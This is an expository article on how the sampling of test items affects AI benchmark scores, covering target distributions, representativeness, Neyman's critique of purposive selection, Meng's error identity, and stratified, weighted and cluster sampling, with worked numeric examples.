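# How the sampling of test items shapes AI benchmark results

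## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. If a language model gets 70 questions right on a benchmark of 100 mathematics questions, its score is 70%. The score reports how the model did on those 100 questions, but few readers care about those questions in particular. They want to know how good the model is at mathematics, or how it will do on the problems their own students or customers bring to it. They therefore have to ask which wider set of problems the 70% is meant to describe.

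In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) gives three possible meanings for a blanket label reading "50 per cent wool": the blanket is half wool on average, a month's production is half wool on average, or any piece the size of a half dollar contains at least some wool. Each meaning requires different cuts of cloth and a different test, and the label means very little until the maker picks one. A benchmark percentage has much the same problem. If the person who wrote or picked the 100 questions had followed a different rule, the same model might have scored 60% or 80%, and neither score would have been a mistake.

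An *item* is one question or task with its scoring rule. The *population* is all the items the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, including those the model never sees. The *target distribution* is the weight that each item in the population carries in the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. These weights can differ between items. For example, a company that wants a model to answer its mail might weight messages by how often they arrive, so that a refund request received a thousand times a week counts a thousand times as much as a complaint received once.

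### The average-case formula

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, puts the population and the weights into one expression. In a simplified notation, let $M$ be the set of items and $i$ a single item in it. A system may answer the same item differently on different occasions, and the grading may be unreliable too, so the formula uses the expected score $s_i$, which is the system's average over many attempts at the item. The target distribution $p$ gives each item a weight $p_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Average-case performance is then

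$$\Phi = \sum_{i \in M} p_i \, s_i$$

A benchmark score estimates the sum of the expected scores on all items, each multiplied by the item's weight. This sum is meaningful only if the item scores are on comparable scales. If one item gives up to 1 point and another up to 10,000, the second will dominate the sum regardless of the intended weights.

An invented population gives the formula some numbers. It holds 10,000 tasks of equal weight, and one model attempts them.

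| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share of the population | Chance that the model solves one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 60% | 0.9 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |

A solved task scores 1 and a failed one 0, so the expected score on a task is the chance of solving it. Weighting these chances gives the model's *true score*, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70, or 70%. Unlike the 70 out of 100 in the mathematics test, this score depends only on the model, the tasks and their weights, so it would be 70% even if nobody ran a test. Evaluators of real systems never have such a table. They have the result of a sample and hope that it is close to the true score.

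An average is one choice among several. Hernández-Orallo sets beside it the worst-case performance, which is the lowest expected score on any item, and the best-case performance, which is the highest:

$$\Phi_{min} = \min_{i \in M} s_i \qquad \Phi_{max} = \max_{i \in M} s_i$$

Neither of these uses the weights. A model that always solves every item except one, which it always fails, has a nearly perfect average but a worst-case performance of zero. For someone who needs software that never wipes a disk, the zero is the figure that matters. Judging by worst-case performance also prevents a system from making up for failures on hard items by solving many easy ones. But if only a sample is available, the worst item may well lie outside it. The minimum over 100 sampled items is always at least as high as the minimum over the whole population.

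Researchers rarely set out to measure best-case performance, but they can come close to it by accident and publish a figure that still looks like an average. Those who test their own method often choose the test problems too, and Hernández-Orallo warns that they can favour suitable problems so heavily that the evaluation is in effect a best-case one. He points to the habit in machine learning of selecting 10 or 20 datasets from the UCI repository, a large public collection.

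### From the population to a sample

When the population is too large to run the model on all of it, the evaluator has to choose which items to run, which is a separate step from defining the population. The evaluator draws these items from a *sampling frame*, the list or source that is actually available, and the frame may miss part of the population. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) gives the example of a statistician who wants to know the number of pigs in Norway and takes a random sample of farms. The answer will be wrong because some pigs live in the towns. The Minister of Agriculture, who wants the figure, has to decide whether the town pigs should count, because this isn't a statistical question. Similarly, the person who will use a benchmark score has to decide what it should cover before anyone can tell whether the frame leaves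 something out.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks for link prediction, recommendation and document retrieval. Li could compare seven of the released benchmarks with the full body of material behind them, and each of the seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of its units. The units differ between benchmarks (users paired with products in one, scientific papers in another), so the percentages describe each benchmark's scope and can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality.

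An exclusion on that scale may change a conclusion. Li was able to check this for only one benchmark, WN18RR, where a model has to rank the correct related concept above a list of other candidates. The concepts come from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Li's declared population has 112,199 concepts, and the benchmark keeps 41,105 of them. Li compared two models on the same test questions with different sets of candidate answers. DistMult placed the right answer above the wrong ones slightly more often than ConvE when the candidates were only the kept concepts, but ConvE did better when they were all the concepts.

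This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and DistMult kept its lead on another common ranking measure. The reversal also disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded concepts, which tend to have few recorded relations, to match the kept ones in that respect. The effect was modest, but it depended on both the population and the target distribution, and the published ranking did not indicate either.

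Once there is a frame, the evaluator needs a *sampling policy*, the rule for drawing items from it. The rule may be random, such as drawing lots, or non-random, such as taking the first 100 items in the file. If the evaluator applied the same policy many times, with a fresh sample each time, the model's scores would vary. Their typical distance from their average is the *standard error*, and the gap between that average and the true value is the *bias*. A policy can have a tiny standard error and a large bias, in which case every repetition gives nearly the same wrong score.

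The two quantities differ because the standard error concerns only the frame. Deming (1961), in *Design of a Replicated Sample to Measure the Change in Value*, explains that if a prescribed sampling procedure were repeated, practically all the results would fall within three standard errors of what a complete count of the frame would give. That count would exclude the town pigs, so the standard error does not reflect their omission, however many farms the statistician visits.

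### Whole population or draw

The population can also be the benchmark itself. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish two quantities that evaluators tend to report simply as "accuracy". "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential items similar to them.

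For benchmark accuracy, the items are the whole population. If the model has attempted all of them, there is no sampling error because there is no other sample to draw, though the score can still vary a little if the model answers differently on another run. For generalized accuracy, the items are a sample from a larger population that nobody has seen in full, so the same 70% is an estimate with a standard error.

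Deming's test for which reading applies to a question is whether a complete count of the frame would answer it. If a buyer wants to know what a shipload of ore is worth, assaying all of it would be enough. A farmer choosing between two varieties of wheat would need more than a complete record of last year's harvest, because the choice concerns future harvests. For a benchmark, the test is whether the model's results on every item would fully answer the question.

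A test score doesn't have to be an estimate if the test taker answers every question of interest. On its *Licence publications* page, Service NSW publishes the questions and answers for the knowledge test that learner drivers in New South Wales, Australia, take in person. A learner who wants to know how much of the material they have mastered can work through the whole list at home and calculate the share they get right.

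Britain had a similar arrangement from 1996, when its theory test began, according to the Driving Standards Agency's *New theory test books published*. The agency ended it on 23 January 2012. In the agency's press release *Better testing for better drivers* (2012), the road safety minister said the aim was for candidates to learn each topic thoroughly, whereas before they could memorise the answers. The agency still had a finite bank of questions, but it now wanted them to represent the whole subject instead of treating knowledge of the bank as the thing to measure.

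Memorisation shows how much the two readings can differ. Hernández-Orallo describes the "big switch" trick, in which a system recognises which problem it is facing and returns a stored solution. On a small public benchmark, such a system can score 100%. That score is correct if the benchmark is the whole population, but nearly worthless as an estimate of performance on other items that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

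The items in a test of mathematical ability must be treated as a draw from a larger set, because the purpose of giving a pupil 20 equations is to learn how well the pupil solves equations in general. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, gives the example of a classroom quiz, which a teacher uses to judge whether pupils can go on to more advanced work. He adds that for this kind of purpose even a complete count is only a bigger sample. For example, tests on all of last month's production still cover only part of what the same machines could have made.

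In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies this idea to language models. He assumes the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, so that the score can be evidence of an underlying skill. He wants to estimate the mean score over the super-population, which is again average-case performance, with an infinite $M$ and with $p$ set by whatever process produced the questions.

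*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists sufficient conditions for inferring that wider average from the score. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them to keep the chance error tolerable. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For example, a random sample from an underlying population can replace independent draws from one distribution.

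The second condition is a problem for many benchmarks because nobody sampled their questions. People wrote them, or collected them from exams and websites, and stopped when they had enough. Miller's framework assumes sampling, starting with the word "suppose". So does the account of error bars in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks. The program reports standard errors by default, and interpreting them requires assuming that the questions are samples from "some distribution of interesting questions in the world". A researcher who copies those standard errors into a paper makes the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

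Deming held that for questions like the farmer's, no one can compute the risk of a wrong decision, however good the data on past harvests. Miller's standard error is still useful, because it measures how much the score would change if other items had been drawn from the same source. But it leaves out any doubt about whether that source resembles the problems the reader has in mind. When the super-population is only assumed to exist, this may well be the larger doubt.

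The effect of changing the items also depends on the choice of reading. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measurement with sets of prompts, distinguishes two cases. If the evaluator defined an outside population in advance, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but the target stays the same. If the set of prompts and its weights are themselves the population, changing the weights changes the target. Scores from two versions of a benchmark may therefore be estimates of one quantity or exact values of two different quantities, and in the second case there is no reason to expect them to agree.

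The readings can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, compares the error bars for some of the models on that benchmark. The bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the items, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy don't differ significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then truthfully report that one model is better at GPQA-Diamond but be unable to tell whether it is better at questions of that kind. NIST says the choice between the two quantities depends on the evaluator's purpose, and recommends that evaluators state explicitly which one they mean.

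## What makes a sample of test items representative

If a benchmark is a sample, people will want it to be representative of the population, but "representative" has no single technical meaning. In *Representative sampling* (1979), the first of a series of papers, Kruskal and Mosteller set out to catalogue how writers use the term. Four of the meanings matter for test items.

A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with the same kinds of things in the same proportions. In 1895, Anders Kiær, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, told the International Statistical Institute that a partial count of this kind could replace a full one. According to *The First Controversy*, a history of the dispute that followed, he required only that the part be "carefully chosen to reflect the whole of that population in miniature".

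Coverage is a looser requirement that the sample include every kind of item, in any proportions. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes how the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the population of France from 30 of its departments, chosen to cover every type of climate. The paper also describes how Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the "average man" led to a nineteenth-century fashion for studying only typical people, who were considered representative.

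"Representative" can also describe how someone drew the sample, whatever the sample contains. A presentation by Langer (2010) collects textbook passages that use the word this way. According to one from 1959, the elements of a representative sample "must have been chosen at random".

A small test set can be representative in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose an evaluator picks ten tasks by hand from the invented population of 10,000: six easy, three medium and one hard. The set is an exact miniature of the population by difficulty, and it covers all three levels. It isn't a set of typical cases, since the typical task is easy and four of these are not. It also isn't a random sample, which matters if the tasks differ in other ways. Perhaps the evaluator preferred tasks with short instructions because they are quicker to check. If the model does better on short instructions at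 every level of difficulty, it will tend to score above its true 70% on this set.

Drawing ten tasks at random would remove the preference for short instructions, but the evaluator would no longer control the mix of difficulty levels. Such a draw has about a 35% chance of containing no hard tasks, and only about an 11% chance of containing exactly six easy tasks, three medium and one hard.

### Random and purposive selection

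Statisticians argued for decades about whether to balance a sample by hand or leave it to chance. According to the survey statistician Brewer, the International Statistical Institute adopted a resolution in 1925 that accepted both random selection and *purposive selection*, in which the statistician deliberately chooses units that together resemble the whole. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) argued that the two methods were not equivalent, and his main example was a large purposive sample that had gone wrong.

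The original sheets of the 1921 Italian census were due for destruction, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to decide which ones to keep for future research. They wanted a sample that would represent the whole country in its main demographic, social, economic and geographic characteristics. They planned to keep 29 of Italy's 214 districts. They calculated that 29 districts drawn at random had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national average income, so they used purposive selection, picking districts whose averages on seven known characteristics, called *controls*, matched the national averages.

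The sample matched the country satisfactorily on the seven controls, but its averages for characteristics that Gini and Galvani had not used as controls often agreed poorly with the national ones. Agreement was even worse for statistics other than averages, such as how widely a characteristic varied, even for the controls.

Neyman traced the trouble to Gini and Galvani's assumption that the controls had a straight-line relationship with the quantities being estimated. Matching the average of a control gives the right average for another quantity only if the two are suitably related. Using the figures for all 214 districts, Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate, one of the controls, and found that the relationship was far from a straight line.

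The same thing can happen with test items. Suppose each easy task in the invented population has a difficulty of 1, each medium task a 2 and each hard task a 3, so that the population's average difficulty is 1.5. A set that is half easy and half medium also averages 1.5, so it is balanced on this control even though it contains no hard tasks. The model from the first section solves easy, medium and hard tasks with chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Because these chances fall in equal steps, its expected score on the balanced set equals its true score of 70%. A second model, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, has a true score of 79% but an expected score of 85% on the balanced set. The evaluator could not tell from the results on that set that the first model's expected score is right and the second's is 6 points too high.

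Neyman built a similar example from nine invented districts. As he made the relation between the control and the outcome less linear, the error from one sample of four districts grew from 0 to 0.71, then 1.43, then 2.14, even though the sample stayed perfectly balanced on the control.

An evaluator could fix the problem in the two-model example by matching the shares of easy, medium and hard tasks instead of the average difficulty. But the set would then be a miniature only in terms of difficulty, and it could still consist entirely of tasks with short instructions. Each added control deals with one feature, which the evaluator first has to identify.

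Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. He called a method representative if it lets the statistician attach a margin of error to every estimate, with the margins missing the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, *whatever the population is like*. He named these margins confidence intervals. Random sampling meets this definition because the statistician controls the chances of selection and can work out how the estimates will vary. Purposive selection doesn't, because its accuracy depends on assumptions about the population that only a much larger inquiry could test.

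This guarantee holds over the long run, but not for any particular sample. Neyman had advised a Polish institute to use random selection for a survey of workers. The survey sorted the country's 123,383 census districts into groups of similar ones (strata), then drew 1,621 of them. The census results that could have confirmed the survey were not yet out, but he defended his advice because he could calculate a limit of 4.5% on the error in certain tables, with a 1% risk of being wrong. He thought that even an unlucky draw would not have made it bad advice. He accepted that a purposive sample can sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed these to the "uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

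Neyman's view largely prevailed. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a later review of the field, credits him with laying the foundations of probability sampling and showing that random sampling within strata was better than balanced sampling as statisticians then practised it. Purposive selection still has defenders, and *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues for the old idea that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features.

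This would be hard to object to if an evaluator knew all the relevant features. But the relevant features are those that determine whether a model solves an item, and they may differ from one model to the next, as they did for the two models above. A random draw balances all features, including those nobody has thought of, but only on average. The balance becomes more precise as the sample grows.

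### An exact formula for the error

A non-random sample may still be representative. *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the example of a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer. This works if the apples are well mixed, but misleads the shopper if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that measures how much this kind of selection affects an estimate.

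Suppose a population has $N$ items and a sample contains $n$ of them, so that the sampled fraction is $f = n/N$. The model has attempted every item once, and its results are fixed: 1 for each item it solved and 0 for each it failed. Then

$$\text{sample score} - \text{population score} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results over the whole population. If the model solved a share $p$ of the items, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The remaining quantity, $\rho$, is the correlation between selection and results, where selection is 1 for every item in the sample and 0 for every other item. It is positive if the sample favours items the model can solve, and negative if the sample favours items the model fails.

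To derive the formula, let $R$ be an item's selection mark (1 if sampled, 0 if not) and $G$ its result. The sample score is the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$, because items outside the sample contribute nothing. Subtracting the population score leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, since a share $f$ of its values are 1. Dividing by $f$ gives the formula. None of these steps requires random sampling, so the formula is exact for any subset.

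In the invented population, let the model solve 7,000 of the 10,000 tasks, so that $\sigma = \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.458$. A benchmark contains 1,000 of the tasks, which makes $f = 0.1$ and the square root equal to 3. If the correlation is 0.05, then

$$0.05 \times 3 \times 0.458 \approx 0.069$$

The model scores about 76.9% on the benchmark, 6.9 points above its true score.

A correlation of 0.05 is small, and the preference behind it would be easy to miss. The benchmark contains about 769 of the 7,000 solved tasks (11%) and about 231 of the 3,000 failed ones (7.7%). An author who slightly prefers clean, well-posed tasks could plausibly produce such a difference unintentionally.

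Random selection doesn't make the correlation exactly zero either, but it keeps it small. Meng shows that for a simple random sample, in which every set of $n$ items is equally likely, the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$. With 10,000 tasks, $\rho$ is therefore typically about 0.01, and the typical error of a random sample of 1,000 is about 1.4 points. The benchmark's error is five times as large. To find a random sample that does as badly, one can set the benchmark's squared error equal to the average squared error of a simple random sample of size $n_{\text{eff}}$:

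$$\rho^2 \, \frac{1-f}{f} = \left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{N}{N-1}$$

The left side is 0.0025 × 9 = 0.0225, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 44. The 1,000 tasks give an estimate of this model's true score about as accurate as 44 randomly drawn tasks would.

The usual error bar would not reflect this error. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 tasks as a random sample would report 76.9% with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points, and the true 70% lies far outside that range. Adding tasks helps less than one might expect. If the benchmark grew to half the population and the correlation stayed at 0.05, the error would fall to 2.3 points, which is typical of a random sample of about 385 tasks, while the reported margin would shrink to little more than 1 point. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this pattern, in which more data make people surer of a wrong answer.

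He himself applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate of Trump's share of the vote about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400.

Whether a given correlation is small depends on the fraction of tasks sampled. If a benchmark samples 1,000 tasks out of a million and the true score is again 70%, a correlation of 0.05 is impossible. Even if the model solved every sampled task, $\rho$ would be only about 0.02, yet the benchmark score would be 30 points too high. Benchmarks usually cover a tiny part of the population they are supposed to describe, so a correlation that seems negligible can produce a large error.

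Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because every item in it has a selection mark of 1 and a constant cannot be correlated with the results. Meng could calculate the correlations for 2016 because the election later revealed the true vote shares. Evaluators seldom see a model's results on the whole population, and if they did, they would not need the sample. The correlation is also specific to each model's results, so the same set of items may barely bias one model's score but inflate another's.

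### How benchmark authors choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers assemble benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024, to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were plainly off topic. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, including how the test items were chosen.

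In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used *convenience sampling*, which means taking items from readily available datasets. Their results section seems to put the total higher, with 12.3% using convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" using it in part. Random or stratified sampling was used by 17.1%, and 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. The most common approach, which 55.2% used at least in part, was "targeted" sampling, in which benchmark authors define a space of tasks and pick items from it strategically. This resembles what Neyman knew as purposive selection, though benchmark authors rarely have anything like the seven national averages that Gini and Galvani tried to match.

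Benchmark developers generated synthetic examples to increase the number of items in 47.5% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues warn that these may not be representative either. Meng's identity helps to explain why adding them may not make the score more accurate. If the generator favours items that models find easy, a larger set will have a narrower error bar around a score that is still too high.

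Bean and colleagues illustrate the effect of convenience sampling with benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, which makes sense for a test of mathematical insight. But language models have trouble with larger numbers, so results on these questions would not predict how well a model handles problems that contain them. In Meng's terms, the setters' choice of numbers introduces a positive correlation between a question being selected and a model solving it.

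The percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each paper. The team had 46 randomly chosen papers reviewed twice, and agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything published after 2024. Still, the percentages would have to be very wrong for random selection to be the normal practice. Most of these benchmarks therefore don't meet the assumption behind Miller's standard errors.

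### Comparing models on a convenience sample

An unrepresentative sample may be good enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. Both models attempt the same items, so if the items are too easy, both scores will be too high, but the gap between them may still be about right. This argument is reasonable, and it is probably the best defence of how researchers build benchmarks now.

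Meng's identity holds for any number attached to the items, including the difference between two models' results. An item's difference is 1 if only model A solved it, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if both solved it or both failed. The average of these differences is A's lead. The error in the lead is the same product as before, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the differences and $\rho$ as the correlation between being selected and the difference. If that correlation is zero, the benchmark gives the right lead even if both scores are 6.9 points too high. The reply therefore assumes that whatever made the author pick an item has nothing to do with which model does better on it.

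Suppose A solves 70% of the 10,000 tasks and B solves 66%. A alone solves 7% and B alone solves 3%, so their results differ on 10% of the tasks. Because the models agree on most tasks, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.31, well below the 0.458 for A's own score, which helps comparisons. But if the benchmark of 1,000 tasks slightly favours B's strengths, with a correlation of −0.05, the error in the lead is still about 4.7 points. That is more than A's true lead of 4 points, so B would come out slightly ahead.

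The assumption is most plausible for models with similar strengths, such as two versions of one system that tend to fail on the same items. It is much less plausible if the source of the items favours one model. A model with weak arithmetic gains more from the convenient numbers in exam questions than one with strong arithmetic, so reusing those questions would understate the difference between them. Similarly, the set of half easy and half medium tasks left the first model's score unchanged but raised the second's by 6 points, which widened the gap from 9 points to 15.

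A sample can misstate the gap between two models and still rank them correctly. The ranking stays correct if the error is smaller than the true gap or favours the stronger model. Only one of Li's 15 pairs of models reversed order, which is somewhat reassuring, although Li could check only one benchmark and kept the test questions the same. A convenience sample is therefore more reliable for ranking two models that differ widely in ability than for ranking close rivals or measuring the size of a lead.

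An evaluator can't check the assumption using only the chosen items, for the same reason that $\rho$ can't be calculated from them. Running both models on a random draw of the excluded items would help show whether the lead is about the same there. But this requires a list of the items that the benchmark left out, and no such list exists if the population is something like "mathematical reasoning".

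## Sampling policies and the error each one brings

Suppose an evaluator has a list of all 10,000 tasks in the invented population and can run the model on only 100 of them. The model's true score is 70%, but the sampling policy can shift its average score to 50% or 90%. The policy also affects the standard error.

### The most common items first

One policy is to take the 100 items with the most weight in the target distribution. Hernández-Orallo calls this naive, although no other 100 items cover as much of the total weight.

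The tasks in the invented population all have equal weight, so testing the rule requires a version with uneven weights. Suppose the tasks are customer requests, and 100 of the easy ones are routine requests that make up 30% of everything customers send. The other 5,900 easy tasks make up another 30%, and the medium and hard tasks still make up 30% and 10%. The model solves each easy task with probability 0.9, routine or not, so its true score is still 70%.

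The rule selects the 100 routine tasks, and the model scores about 90% on them. That would be the right figure for a company that only wants to automate routine requests, but it is 20 points too high as an estimate of the score on all requests. Repeating the policy doesn't reduce the error, because it selects the same 100 tasks every time.

Hernández-Orallo mainly objects that such a sample is predictable. Developers can work out which items will be in the test, and he expects their systems to specialise in them. If developers tuned this model until it solved all 100 routine tasks, its test score would rise from 90% to 100%, but its true score would rise only from 70% to 73%.

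### Random draws and their weights

For *simple random sampling*, the evaluator can number the tasks, let a computer pick 100 numbers, and report the plain score. In the original population, where all tasks weigh the same, the variance of the results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points. (The sample is only 1% of the population, so the correction for a finite population is negligible.)

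The weakness of this policy is that it doesn't use what the evaluator already knows about the tasks. A sample contains ten hard tasks on average, but four or sixteen would not be unusual, and the score falls as the number of hard tasks rises.

Uneven weights cause a more serious problem. If the tasks are customer requests, a simple random sample contains far too few routine ones, and the evaluator has to correct for this. The standard correction is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let $S$ be the sample, $p_i$ the weight of item $i$ in the target distribution, $y_i$ the model's result on it, and $\pi_i$ the chance that the item enters the sample. The estimate is

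$$\hat{\Phi} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i \, y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes an item with a 1 in 100 chance of selection count as 100 items. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator to measure the accuracy of image classifiers when only some of the images have labels. The estimator is unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection. The most-common-first rule gives 9,900 tasks no chance, so weighting cannot remove its bias.

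An unbiased estimate can still vary too much between samples to be useful. In a simple random sample of 100 customer requests, each task has a 0.01 chance of selection, and a routine task has a weight of 0.003. Each routine task in the sample therefore counts for 0.003 / 0.01, or 30% of the total. The sample contains one such task on average. About 36% of samples contain none, and their estimates average about 43%. The average rises to 70% for samples with exactly one routine task and to about 97% for samples with two. Horvitz-Thompson weights usually fail in this way, with a few heavily weighted items dominating the estimate.

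*Probability-proportional sampling* avoids this by drawing each item with a chance proportional to its weight. The ratio $p_i/\pi_i$ is then the same for every item, so the plain score is the estimate. About 30 of the 100 draws are routine requests, and the standard error returns to 4.6 points. An item drawn more than once counts each time. The policy relies on accurate weights. If customers' habits change, a sample drawn with last year's weights will estimate the score for last year's mix of requests.

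Hernández-Orallo argues that drawing items in proportion to the target distribution is generally not the best policy, even if the weights are right. The evaluator can draw items at other rates and correct for this afterwards. If two items are so similar that the result on one predicts the result on the other, running both is wasteful, since one can be given the weight of both. He therefore recommends a more diverse sample than a proportional draw would give. The simplest way to get one is to divide the items into groups.

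### Stratified sampling

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator sorts the items into strata and draws a set number at random from each. The estimate is the score in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the population. If stratum $h$ has share $W_h$, $n_h$ sampled tasks, and results with variance $\sigma_h^2$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 \, \sigma_h^2}{n_h}}$$

The easy, medium and hard tasks in the original population can serve as strata. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their variances are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

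With *proportional allocation*, the sample has the same mix as the population: 60 easy tasks, 30 medium and 10 hard. Every task has the same chance of selection, so the plain score needs no weights. The formula simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.09}{100}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.138}{100}} \approx 0.037$$

The total variance of 0.21 has fallen to 0.138 because the mix of difficulty levels no longer varies from sample to sample.

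Proportional allocation is a safe choice because, even if the strata are unrelated to the model's results, it is about as precise as simple random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues tried it on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, after sorting the images into ten strata by the predicted chance that CLIP would classify them correctly. They needed only about a tenth as many labels for the same precision on the CIFAR-10 image set, but saved none on DMLab Frames.

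An evaluator who has already drawn a simple random sample can get a similar gain from the *difference estimator*. It starts from the average predicted result over the whole population, then adds the average amount by which the sampled results exceed their predictions. If the predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three levels, the standard error is again 3.7 points. Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise. Fogliato and colleagues found that the estimator sometimes did substantially worse than the plain score when they used a model's uncorrected confidence as the prediction.

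*Equal allocation* takes the same number of tasks from each stratum, or as close as possible, here 34 easy, 33 medium and 33 hard. This is useful for reporting a separate score for each level. Using 33 hard tasks instead of ten reduces the standard error of the score on hard tasks from about 9.5 points to about 5. But hard tasks then make up a third of the sample and only a tenth of the population, so the overall score has to weight each level by its share of the population.

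Suppose the model solves 31 of the 34 easy tasks, 16 of the 33 medium ones and 3 of the 33 hard ones. It has solved 50 out of 100. Each easy task stands for 6,000/34 ≈ 176 tasks in the population, each medium task for about 91, and each hard task for about 30. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is therefore

$$\frac{31 \times 176.5 + 16 \times 90.9 + 3 \times 30.3}{10{,}000} \approx 0.702$$

The weighted estimate is right on average, with a standard error of 4.1 points. An evaluator who forgets the weights and reports the plain score will get (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 50% on average, which is 20 points too low, with a smaller standard error of 3.8 points.

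*Neyman allocation*, from Neyman's 1934 paper, gives the lowest possible standard error for a given set of strata. It allocates tasks in proportion to $W_h \sigma_h$, so strata that are larger or have more variable results get more. The three products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which gives 50 easy tasks, 42 medium and 8 hard. The standard error is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the sample size, or 0.36/10 = 3.6 points. This estimate also needs weights.

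The last column of the table gives the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error.

| Policy, 100 tasks | Easy, medium, hard | Average estimate | Standard error | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | varies | 70% | 4.6 points | 100 |
| Proportional strata | 60, 30, 10 | 70% | 3.7 points | 152 |
| Neyman allocation | 50, 42, 8 | 70% | 3.6 points | 162 |
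| Equal allocation, weighted | 34, 33, 33 | 70% | 4.1 points | 126 |
| Equal allocation, unweighted | 34, 33, 33 | 50% | 3.8 points | 5 |

Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation by only a tenth of a point here, and it requires the evaluator to know how variable the results are in each stratum before running the test. In practice, evaluators learn the variability from the same samples they use for the estimate, so *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a sequential decision problem.

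A wrong guess can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample. Suppose the evaluator takes the figures from a stronger model that solves 99.9% of the easy tasks, 80% of the medium ones and half of the hard ones. The easy tasks then seem hardly worth testing, so the sample has 10 easy tasks, 64 medium and 26 hard. But the model under test fails one easy task in ten, and only ten tasks represent the easy 60% of the population. The standard error is 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for a simple random sample. Fogliato and colleagues found the same problem on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs, where Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to images that CLIP seemed almost certain to get right. They recommend proportional allocation as the default.

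### Cluster sampling

In *cluster sampling*, the evaluator draws some groups of items and uses every item in them. This often takes less work, because the evaluator can set up one software project for ten tasks or find one text for ten questions. If the groups are the same size and equally likely to be drawn, every item is equally likely to be drawn too, so the evaluator can average the item scores without weights.

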